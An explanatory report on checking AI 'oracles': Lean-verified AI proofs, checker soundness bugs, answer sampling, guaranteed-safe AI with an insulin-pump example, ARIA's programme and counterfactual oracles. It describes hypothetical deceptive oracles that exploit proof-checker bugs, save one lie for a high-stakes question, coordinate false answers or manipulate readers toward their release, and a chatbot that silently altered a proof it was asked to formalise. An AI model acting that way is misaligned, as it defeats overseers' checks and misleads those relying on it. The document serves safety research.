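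*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the paper has 70 pages and the Lean proof has 324 files and about 73,000 lines. No human mathematician had checked the proof when it was released. But Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that it passed three independently written checkers. Less than four hours after Anthropic released its proof, OpenAI released its own, which uses a different approach and has about 440,000 lines of Lean.

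In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d steps along the edges of a flat-sided shape are always enough to get from one corner to any other, where n is the number of faces and d the number of dimensions. A cube has 6 faces in 3 dimensions, and its opposite corners are 3 edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5 per cent more steps than that, so attention moved to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that some polynomial in n and d always bounds the number of steps. Gil Kalai ran an online collaboration that tried to settle this in 2010. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes OpenAI's result, released on November 24, 2026, that no polynomial is enough. According to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026), the preprint has 57 pages and a Lean proof.

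In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports that they have not looked at the proof but believe the result because it has a Lean certificate. Here an expert relied on a checker to accept an AI system's answer to a major question in optimization, as operators would under the oracle proposal.

Not every AI-written result comes with this assurance. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of its published results have no Lean proof and may have problems. A Lean proof may also cover only part of a paper. One OpenAI preprint of November 24 determines how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers, but its Lean proof covers only part of that result. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found a second major theorem, about the size of circuits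 that detect duplicates in a list, among the intermediate steps. OpenAI had not announced this theorem, and the Lean proof did not fully cover it. Readers therefore need to know which statements the checker accepted.

### Misstated theorems

A formal theorem, like any formal specification, can be exact and still not mean what its author intended, and a proof checker cannot detect the mismatch. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. If a formal version leaves out "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ refutes it, and an oracle could truthfully report a disproof. A contradictory premise instead makes a theorem true whatever it concludes. For example, a theorem that assumes a whole number is both even and odd is always true, because no such number exists.

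A formal statement of VP ≠ VNP can be wrong in a less obvious way. Anthropic's theorem covers every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations, including some in which 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same in those fields, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. A formal statement that the permanent is hard over every field would therefore be false, and the proof has to use another polynomial for those cases.

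*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested how well checking catches planted errors in proofs about models of a game. The Lean-based procedure rejected all 12 invalid proofs, nine of which would have supported conclusions that the game contradicts. Lean's kernel accepted all six theorems that were true only because their premises could not hold or because they covered no starting positions, but a separate audit of the statements flagged them. Neither check found statements about the wrong goal or errors in the model's rules. Finding those requires a comparison with the actual game, which is not part of the formal problem.

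Unproved assumptions can also enter a theorem during ordinary work. Lean lets authors mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", and a standard command lists every gap and extra axiom on which a theorem depends. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) describes how a project removed one such gap by turning the unproved claim into an explicit premise of the theorem. This is legitimate, and the theorem then states what it assumes, but the command no longer reports the assumption, so people have to notice it by reading the theorem. A later change in the same project relaxed the list of permitted axioms while a gap remained, and an audit caught it after fourteen minutes.

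The part a person has to read can be fairly short. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in just under two weeks. A program called a comparator confirmed that the statement they proved was the same as the one already in Lean's mathematical library. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been formalising the theorem by hand, measured the proof at 13.4 million lines. He then had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and it found only about 100, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Fermat's theorem is a favourable case, because its statement uses only whole numbers and a trusted version already existed. For a new theorem about circuits or fluids, someone also has to read the chain of definitions it depends on.

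A correct formal theorem also does not guarantee that the English paper published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this proof in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and the checker accepted the result. The theorem was true, but the checker's acceptance was no evidence that the supplied proof was valid.

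Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves less. Another estimate differs in both its formula and its derivation. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and do not say that the paper is wrong, but they show that anyone who borrows an intermediate result from the paper must check it separately. They also argue that no algorithm can translate mathematical English faithfully in general. Operators can avoid much of this problem by writing the formal statement themselves and using only the fact that the oracle proved it.

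### Faults in the checker

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug can undermine every result, because any statement follows from a contradiction. In July 2026 Lean accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains that the disproof, by Ramana Kumar, was wrong but also passed nanoda, an independently written checker.

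Lean's kernel lacked one check, the version of nanoda from a week earlier lacked another, and the false proof exploited both omissions. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, writes in the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* that Kumar, who had used an AI model, thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. Lean (2026) released a fix on July 28 and advised people who check possibly malicious proofs to also update nanoda.

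AI systems helped to find several other faults in the same few months. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find one that was repaired in Lean on July 22. The version of September 14 fixed three more, whose discovery the Lean project attributes to adversarial testing with AI. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), an OpenAI agent used one of those three to produce two different proofs of a contradiction. Other faults lay outside the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits used a bug in how Lean handled text to make it display a short, nonsensical proof as correct. In older versions, one search command could report success although no proof had passed the kernel, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026).

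*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* lists three ways to gain confidence in a kernel: recheck the proof with an independent program, prove the kernel correct in a further theory, or keep the kernel small enough for people to inspect. The first is already practical. Lean's public results page *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows at least a dozen checkers running on the same test case.

Even a flawless checker depends on its rules being consistent, meaning that they never prove both a statement and its opposite. Consistency is enough to trust a proof of a theorem like Fermat's. If the rules proved the theorem but it were false, some particular numbers a, b, c and n would violate it, and multiplying them out would prove the violation by the same rules, making the rules inconsistent. The argument doesn't work for the Collatz conjecture, because the sequence from a number that never reached 1 might go on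 forever without repeating, and no finite calculation would have to reveal this. Trusting a proof of such a statement requires the stronger assumption that the rules prove only true statements.

For ordinary mathematics, these faults are a modest worry, because a proof written in good faith is unlikely to run into an unknown bug and later versions of the checker can test it again. A deceptive oracle, however, would look for bugs, and the record of 2026 suggests that capable models are good at finding them. Rute had already complained in December 2025 that Lean had no clear notion of correctness for adversarial proofs. Rechecking after a repair would eventually expose a false theorem, but that may not help operators who have already acted on it. Operators would do better to run several independent, up-to-date checkers before acting, and to wait longer when more depends on the answer.

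### True answers that nobody understands

A checked proof can leave people knowing that something is true without knowing why. Henry Yuen, who had spent years on a problem in quantum computing, presumed that OpenAI's solution to it was correct because it had a Lean proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he still expects to need time to digest the argument, and calls the reasoning that OpenAI released with it interesting but opaque. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians complain of a flood of papers that people can barely understand. In September 2026, Terence Tao and other Fields Medalists argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real aim of understanding.

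Part of the problem for an oracle's operators is practical, because they may need an expert to see how little a correct theorem changes in practice. The Hirsch result rules out a polynomial-time version of the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning and allocation problems, if the method may only move from corner to corner along the edges. Huiberts explains why it would be a mistake for companies to stop using the method, as someone who knew only the theorem might suggest. Real implementations use tricks that the theorem does not cover, and a version that slightly shifts the problem's limits does run in polynomial time. The smallest shape in the disproof also has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions.

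This reduces the strategy's usefulness more than its safety. Operators who need one precise fact can use a theorem without following its proof. If they want ideas they can apply elsewhere, or help deciding what to ask next, they have to study the oracle's explanations, which proof checkers don't verify.

### Answers that are costly to check

For most questions, an oracle cannot send a proof with its answer. If it predicts the melting points of new compounds, for example, a chemist might need a day in the laboratory to test each prediction. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested checking a random selection of answers. If a fraction e of all answers is wrong, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when e is 0.3 per cent. So if the chemist finds no errors in 1,000 tests, the error rate is below about 0.3 per cent, at the 95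 per cent confidence level. In general, n tests without an error put the rate below roughly 3/n.

The chemist's 1,000 tests are good evidence about the average prediction but very poor evidence about any particular one. Among a million predictions, an error rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean 3,000 wrong ones. If only one prediction were false, the tests would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including it, and the chemist would have to test 950,000 compounds for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. An honest but imperfect oracle's errors are scattered more or less at random, and most do little harm. But a deceptive oracle might need only one false answer, which it could save for a high-stakes question.

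The calculation also assumes that the oracle cannot predict which answers people will test. If it can, a perfect record on tested answers implies nothing about the others, so the operators should choose the sample at random after the oracle has answered. They can improve the odds further by testing every answer that would lead to a large or irreversible decision and sampling the rest. But some of the most important answers, such as a prediction of how an economy would respond to a new currency, cannot be tested without making the decision they would inform.

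Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also proposed putting the same question to several different oracles and comparing their answers. Suppose two oracles each get 1 per cent of questions wrong, independently, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. They will agree on a wrong answer about once in 100,000 questions. Sarma and Hay similarly say that agreement between mathematical software systems with fundamentally different designs should increase confidence. Comparison also takes little human effort, because people only need to investigate when the oracles disagree.

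The weakness is the assumption that the oracles' wrong answers are independent. If both oracles learned from the same mistaken textbook, they could agree on a wrong answer as often as once in 100 questions, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Deceptive oracles might coordinate if they could communicate. They might also tell the same lie without contact, since systems with quite different goals can share an instrumental goal, such as getting more computing power, and so benefit from the same false answer.

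## Proving that a system's actions in the world meet a safety specification

An oracle can attach a proof to its answer to a mathematical question, but not to its advice about a drug dose, because a theorem can't describe an actual patient directly. One workaround is to build a mathematical model of the patient, prove what the dose would do in that model, and verify the proof with a proof checker. People then have to judge how closely the model matches the patient.

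In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave this approach its name and most of its vocabulary. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. A self-driving car's road-test results hold only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. A deceptive system might also recognise that it is being tested. Their preferred comparison is with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers with a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

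### World model, specification and verifier

This approach pairs an AI system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does, assuming the world behaves as the model describes.

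The system follows a policy π, a rule that picks each action based on all earlier observations and actions. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates this number or narrows it to a range. The system meets the specification if the result is good enough, for example if the whole range lies above 0.999.

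The model returns a set of distributions because people cannot put odds on everything they don't know. A forecaster can say that the chance of rain is 30 per cent, but nobody has a reliable probability for how a particular person will respond to a new kind of machine. The model can list the responses it allows for without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe under each one.

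Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part from weak to strong. The weakest options include a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, a specification in ordinary language that another AI interprets, and ad hoc tests. The strongest include a world model that someone has verified against the laws of physics, a specification that covers everything people might want, and a proof short enough for a person to read. The AI that chooses the actions can remain opaque, since its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them. This resembles boxing, with the verifier controlling the only channel out.

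### An insulin pump

Suppose an AI system writes the dosing program for an insulin pump. Insulin lowers blood glucose, and a person whose glucose falls too far can faint or die. The specification is that glucose must never fall below 4 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The numbers here are illustrative.

Every five minutes the pump reads a glucose sensor and chooses a dose. Let G be the wearer's true glucose level and I the units of insulin in the body that have not acted yet. In the world model, each unit lowers glucose by at most 2 mmol/L when it acts, and it can act quickly or slowly. Nothing else lowers glucose, and food can raise it by any amount. The sensor never reads more than 0.5 mmol/L too high.

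The program gives a dose of u units only if

reading − 0.5 − 2 × (I + u) ≥ 4

If the reading is 9.5 and no earlier insulin is still active, the largest permitted dose is (9.5 − 0.5 − 4)/2 = 2.5 units. If 1 unit is still active, the pump can add only 1.5.

The proof uses the quantity G − 2I, which is the lowest level glucose could reach if all the active insulin acted at once. Any dose that passes the test leaves this quantity at 4 or more. When an amount a of insulin acts, G falls by at most 2a and I falls by a, so G − 2I cannot fall. Food can only increase it. So if G − 2I starts at 4 or more, it stays at 4 or more, and so does G, which is never smaller than G − 2I. The proof covers every sequence of meals and every rate of absorption, which no number of trials could do.

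| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| In every case the model allows, the dosing rule keeps glucose at 4 mmol/L or above | Proved |
| The pump's program follows the dosing rule | Provable, by a separate proof about the code |
| G − 2I is at least 4 when the pump starts | Assumed |
| A unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 2 mmol/L, and nothing else lowers it | Assumed |
| The sensor never reads more than 0.5 mmol/L too high | Assumed |
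| The pump delivers the dose that its program orders, and the wearer takes no other insulin | Assumed |
| 4 mmol/L is the right limit | Chosen by people |

If one of the assumptions is false, the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees the wearer's safety. For example, exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin. If each unit lowered glucose by 3 mmol/L during a long run, the permitted 2.5 units could take a true level of 9.5 mmol/L down to 2. The designers could build the higher sensitivity into the model, which would reduce the largest dose to about 1.7 units. But if they allowed for any sensitivity, however high, the only dose they could prove safe would be zero.

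A pump that never delivers insulin also meets the specification, and it would kill a wearer who depends on it. Adding an upper limit on glucose would rule out such a pump. But the model puts no restriction on what the wearer eats, and no safe dose can keep up with every possible meal. To prove that a pump keeps glucose below the limit, the designers would have to assume something about the wearer's meals.

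Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The pump makes 288 decisions a day, or 105,120 a year. With an ε of one in a million, the guarantee is 99.97 per cent for a day but only 90 per cent for a year. A guarantee of 99.9 per cent for a year would need an ε of about one in 100 million. Because ε has to come from data about real wearers, the final figure still rests partly on the kind of evidence that the proof was meant to improve on.

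### Proofs from an untrusted system

Eight months before Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that people could let an AI they don't trust do most of the work. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the task into discovering the necessary knowledge, writing the specification, writing the program and proving that the program meets the specification. They would let the AI do everything except write the specification, which people should control with its help. The AI must also have no influence over the proof checker. In the pump example, a hostile AI could write the dosing program and the proof, and the checker would still reject any program that broke the rule.

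This extends proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis in which software comes with a proof of its own properties. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run only programs with a valid proof, and drones, laboratory machines and factories that check for one before they act. They expected most of these programs not to be neural networks, which looked far too messy to verify. Instead, an AI would learn a task, and other tools would turn what it had learned into ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy case in which a network had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. The researchers then proved in Dafny, a verification language, that the program adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data.

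In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing the program and finding the proof, and they expected AI to master both soon. The results of 2026 have confirmed that expectation for proofs in mathematics, but there has been no comparable advance in deciding what to prove about a pump or a power grid.

They also make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI. Kurt Gödel proved that any statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find. This reasoning is sound for a finite machine whose description is complete. For a pump and its wearer, the lack of a proof may mean only that the axioms don't settle something, such as the effect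 of exercise. In practice, people also rarely know that no proof exists, only that nobody has found one.

### What the model leaves out

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by advocates of the approach, names Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) as the two most substantive critiques. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of approaches, but thinks that many papers promise too much.

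Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that anything people prove about the physical world is about a rough approximation of it. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a designer would need a model of how it affects the human body. Dickson notes that one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. Even a perfect model would have to start from detailed measurements of the body in question, a difficulty that Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote. Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models or measurements.

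Dickson also took advocates to be promising failure rates of effectively zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British research programme in this field, replied that this misdescribes the approach, because a specification can refer to probabilities and the aim is a quantifiable risk. This reply describes the position of Dalrymple and colleagues fairly, but it fits Tegmark and Omohundro less well, since they write of making sure that an AI never lies and never invents bioweapons. If the aim is only to bound the risk, critics can reasonably ask how low the bound will be for anything as complicated as a virus.

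Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, they argue that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, they argue that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that a world where such an AI is possible must be predictable enough to model. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI with harmful aims needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas the verifier has to bound the results of everything the system might do.

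Their third answer is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a model merely makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because a doctor who read the assumptions about the pump could object that wearers go running. But a trial on real wearers would include some who run, even if nobody had thought of it. Designers therefore have good reason to want both a theorem, which covers every case in the model, and a trial, which covers some cases the modeller forgot.

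To guard against gaps in a model, designers can make it deliberately pessimistic, so that it allows for everything that could really happen and more. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that such models could be feasible and still yield useful guarantees. The pump shows the difficulty on a small scale, since every allowance for the unexpected reduces the dose. The same commenter supported monitoring systems while they run, but thought it would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful to them, because the guarantee holds only while the model fits the world, and a monitor can check whether it still does. Dalrymple and colleagues propose switching off a system when observations contradict its model, or handing over to a simpler backup where switching off would itself be dangerous, as in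 a moving car.

### Defining harm

A glucose level is easy to specify because it is a number, but most people would rather have a guarantee that a system does no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm, which they offer only as a starting point. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the pump gives 2.5 units of insulin and the wearer faints, which has a utility of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a dose of 1 unit would have led to an ordinary afternoon with a utility of 0.9. The dose caused harm if the default is a normal day, with a utility of 0.8, but not if the default is life without insulin, with a utility of 0.2. The definition is exact once someone has chosen the utilities and the default, but those choices include much of what people disagree about.

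The difficulty grows with the range of things a system can do. Whether a chatbot's advice will harm someone may depend on facts about that person's health, family or bank account. A designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot predicts will be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its internal predictions. A measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints, might work well until a system started optimising it.

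Omohundro replied to Dickson that a DNA synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from an authority that has approved it. Engineers then wouldn't have to define harm for the machine or have it predict whether a sequence is harmful. They might well be able to prove that a machine follows this rule, because it concerns signatures rather than biology. The people who approve the sequences would still have to judge which ones are harmful, and the proof wouldn't show whether they judge well.

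### From plain language to formal rules

Even when people agree on a rule, it has to be translated into a formal language, and language models increasingly do this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents built on language models. It found that the translations usually follow the grammar of the formal language but often have the wrong meaning. On one benchmark, which used a standard language for planning problems, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning.

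Suppose a bank requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening an account. A faulty translation of this rule into a formula might require both steps but leave out their order. The formula would still be well-formed, and a verifier would correctly report that a plan satisfies it even if the plan opens the account first. The bank would then have a proof of the wrong rule and would probably trust the agent more than if it had no proof.

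The review also covers attempts to block unsafe actions as an agent works. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent. In another, of agents that carry out transactions for customers, blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. A specification for single actions can therefore fail to make the whole task safe, just as an insulin pump could give several small doses that are harmless alone but dangerous together. The rule in the pump example prevents this by counting the insulin that is already active.

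Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty, because each is based on one or two studies in a narrow domain. Newer models may well translate better than those in the benchmark, but the remaining errors may become harder to spot as they become rarer.

### Hardware and people

A proof about the pump's program assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend verification to the hardware, with sealed devices that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. That would deal with many attacks, but a proof about a sealed device still depends on a model of the device.

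A hospital must also know that the pump on the ward matches the one described in the proof, with the same circuits and no manufacturing defects. Dickson argues that checking this would require continual, intrusive inspections. That would make the proof much less portable than a mathematical proof, which anyone with a proof checker can verify on their own computer.

People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model should allow for a wide range of human behaviour instead of trying to predict it, as the pump's model does with meals. This works when the system is safe whatever the person does, but not when the system gives advice, because if the model allows a doctor to respond in any way, some responses to even the best advice will be disastrous. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology,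 or a specification that forbids an AI to exploit it. The commenter suspected that the approach would have to rule out such systems or limit them to tasks that people can verify formally, and asked how much valuable work that would leave. This is a serious gap for oracles and tools, because they act on the world mainly through the people who read their output.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

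The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research for the British government, has been putting the approach into practice since 2024. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59 million. In the programme's original thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep those actions within an agreed specification.

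The work had three parts, each meant to refute a common objection. The first would build tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs, to answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The second would train AI systems that provably met their specifications, to answer the claim that such systems could never compete economically. The third would put a system into real use, perhaps to balance an electricity grid, to answer the claim that nobody would adopt one. Dalrymple hoped that success would also persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Using a simple game-theoretic model, he estimated that they would have reason to cooperate if the necessary research took less than 15 years and gatekept AI delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

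ARIA abandoned the second part in November 2025. It explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems had advanced so fast that it would do more good by broadening the tools than by investing in specialised AI to use them. ARIA later changed the third part too, cancelling a planned round of funding for physical applications and turning to cybersecurity. According to ARIA, the programme had relied on the possibility that the most dangerous AI would not become openly available, and progress had ruled this out. Existing projects on physical applications could finish, and the contracts and aims for the tools stayed the same.

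In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, set out a revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. It moves £18 million from the cancelled training work to the tools. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. This is a larger retreat than the change in budget, because the original plan was for powerful AI to act only through a verifier, while the new one aims to protect software and infrastructure from AI that nobody has verified.

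The new focus suits the method. The text of a program is already a mathematical object, so a model of it can leave out much less than a model of a patient. ARIA does not say, however, that modelling the physical world proved too hard. It has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA still lists energy grids, supply chains and medical devices as later targets.

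Ammann also accepts some of the critics' points as open problems, including how an outsider can tell that a proof applies to the system they are dealing with. According to the thesis, as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must read and audit carefully. AI agents are also meant to help write these. How much they can help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, and the thesis does not settle whether the best models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

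## Removing the oracle's reason to manipulate its readers

Even a perfect box lets answers out, and people act on them. A verifier can check what a machine does but not how a reader will respond, so some researchers have tried to design oracles that gain nothing from the response. Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a deliberately pessimistic model in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release, and release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will choose such an output whatever the question. They chose this model because a design that is safe under these conditions should also be safe under milder ones, and they do not claim to know how easily an answer could manipulate people.

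An oracle can have an incentive to manipulate its readers even when it has no prospect of release. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a respected question-answering system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the system is rewarded for a correct answer. The system stays in its box and answers accurately, but its reward favours an answer that causes the company to fail.

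### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts once people know about it. The bankruptcy forecast is self-fulfilling. A forecast can also be self-defeating, as when a warning of rising Covid-19 cases leads governments to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes both as shifts in the data, because releasing the model changes the world it has to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that a forecaster can therefore do well either by learning about the world or by steering it.

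Readers increasingly have good reason to act on AI forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus by only 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance.

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if the forecast does not affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

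f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent, called fixed points, come true exactly because the second term is then zero. Under the quadratic rule, a fixed point p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p). This is 0.09 for both 10 and 90 per cent, so the rule gives the same expected score whether the bank is fairly safe or will probably collapse. A forecast of 100 per cent has the lowest expected penalty of any forecast, only 0.054. It is inaccurate, because the probability of a run rises only to 94.6 per cent, but no other forecast makes a run as likely.

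A different scoring rule helps only with yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for these events, a suitable proper rule can make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect the event. But under such a rule, a human expert might have to be paid millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the forecast with the best quadratic score differed from the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.10. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already shown that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

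Accuracy would not be enough in any case. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that there is always an efficient way to find predictions that influence events and still match them, but that such predictions are not always desirable. The 90 per cent forecast for the bank is an example. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training the forecaster in rounds instead. Developers publish a forecast, observe the resulting probability, adjust the forecast to match it, and repeat. The forecaster then has no preference among fixed points, but the starting point decides which one it reaches. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50 per cent drifts down to 10, while one of 70 per cent drifts up to 90, so the procedure could still cause the bank's collapse without anyone aiming for it.

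A forecaster that learns only from historical records cannot improve its score by influencing events, because those events are already over. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several hypothetical ways in which such a system could still come to steer events. It might search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores, either by design or because it learned to. Economic competition might favour the models with the best records, including any whose forecasts came true because people believed them, even if no model understood its own influence. Or a system trained on history might start to take its influence into account once it knows that its forecasts have readers.

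### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward for accuracy only when nobody reads its answer. For each question, there is a small random chance of an "erasure", in which an automatic system stores the answer without ever showing it to anyone, waits for the outcome and calculates the reward. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before reading its answer.

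Let F be the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, let o be the oracle's answer, and let S be a proper scoring rule. Let I_E be 1 if an erasure E happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

The best answer follows in four steps.

1. If an erasure has probability q, the expected reward is q times the expected score in an erasure, plus (1 − q) times zero.
2. In an erasure nobody has read o, so o cannot affect F. The probabilities of the different values of F are the same whatever the oracle answers.
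3. The answer does not affect q either. The oracle therefore maximises its expected reward by maximising its expected score in an erasure.
4. Because S is proper, that score is highest when o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

When people read the answer, the oracle's reward is zero whatever the answer says, even if it would lead to the oracle's release. The oracle is therefore indifferent to what readers do. This argument requires that no answer can corrupt the automatic scorer, which does process the answer. If one could, step 2 would no longer cover everything that affects the reward. The oracle must also be unable to influence whether an erasure happens.

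Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. In an erasure, the companies earn their base profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read a company's forecast, it earns 70 per cent of its base profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast.

For the company with a base profit of 6, a fully trained oracle forecasts 6, which is correct in an erasure. When people read that forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast x that remains true after people read it must satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. An ordinary oracle, rewarded for accuracy in the cases people read, would have a reason to answer 10.5 and so raise the profit to match.

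The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased, but not when people read them. More training would not have helped, because even a network that has learned its task perfectly makes forecasts that fall short by 30 per cent of the base profit when people read them. The experiment illustrates what a counterfactual oracle predicts, but it provides little evidence about safety, because such a simple network could not have planned to manipulate anyone under either reward.

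### The price of an unread answer

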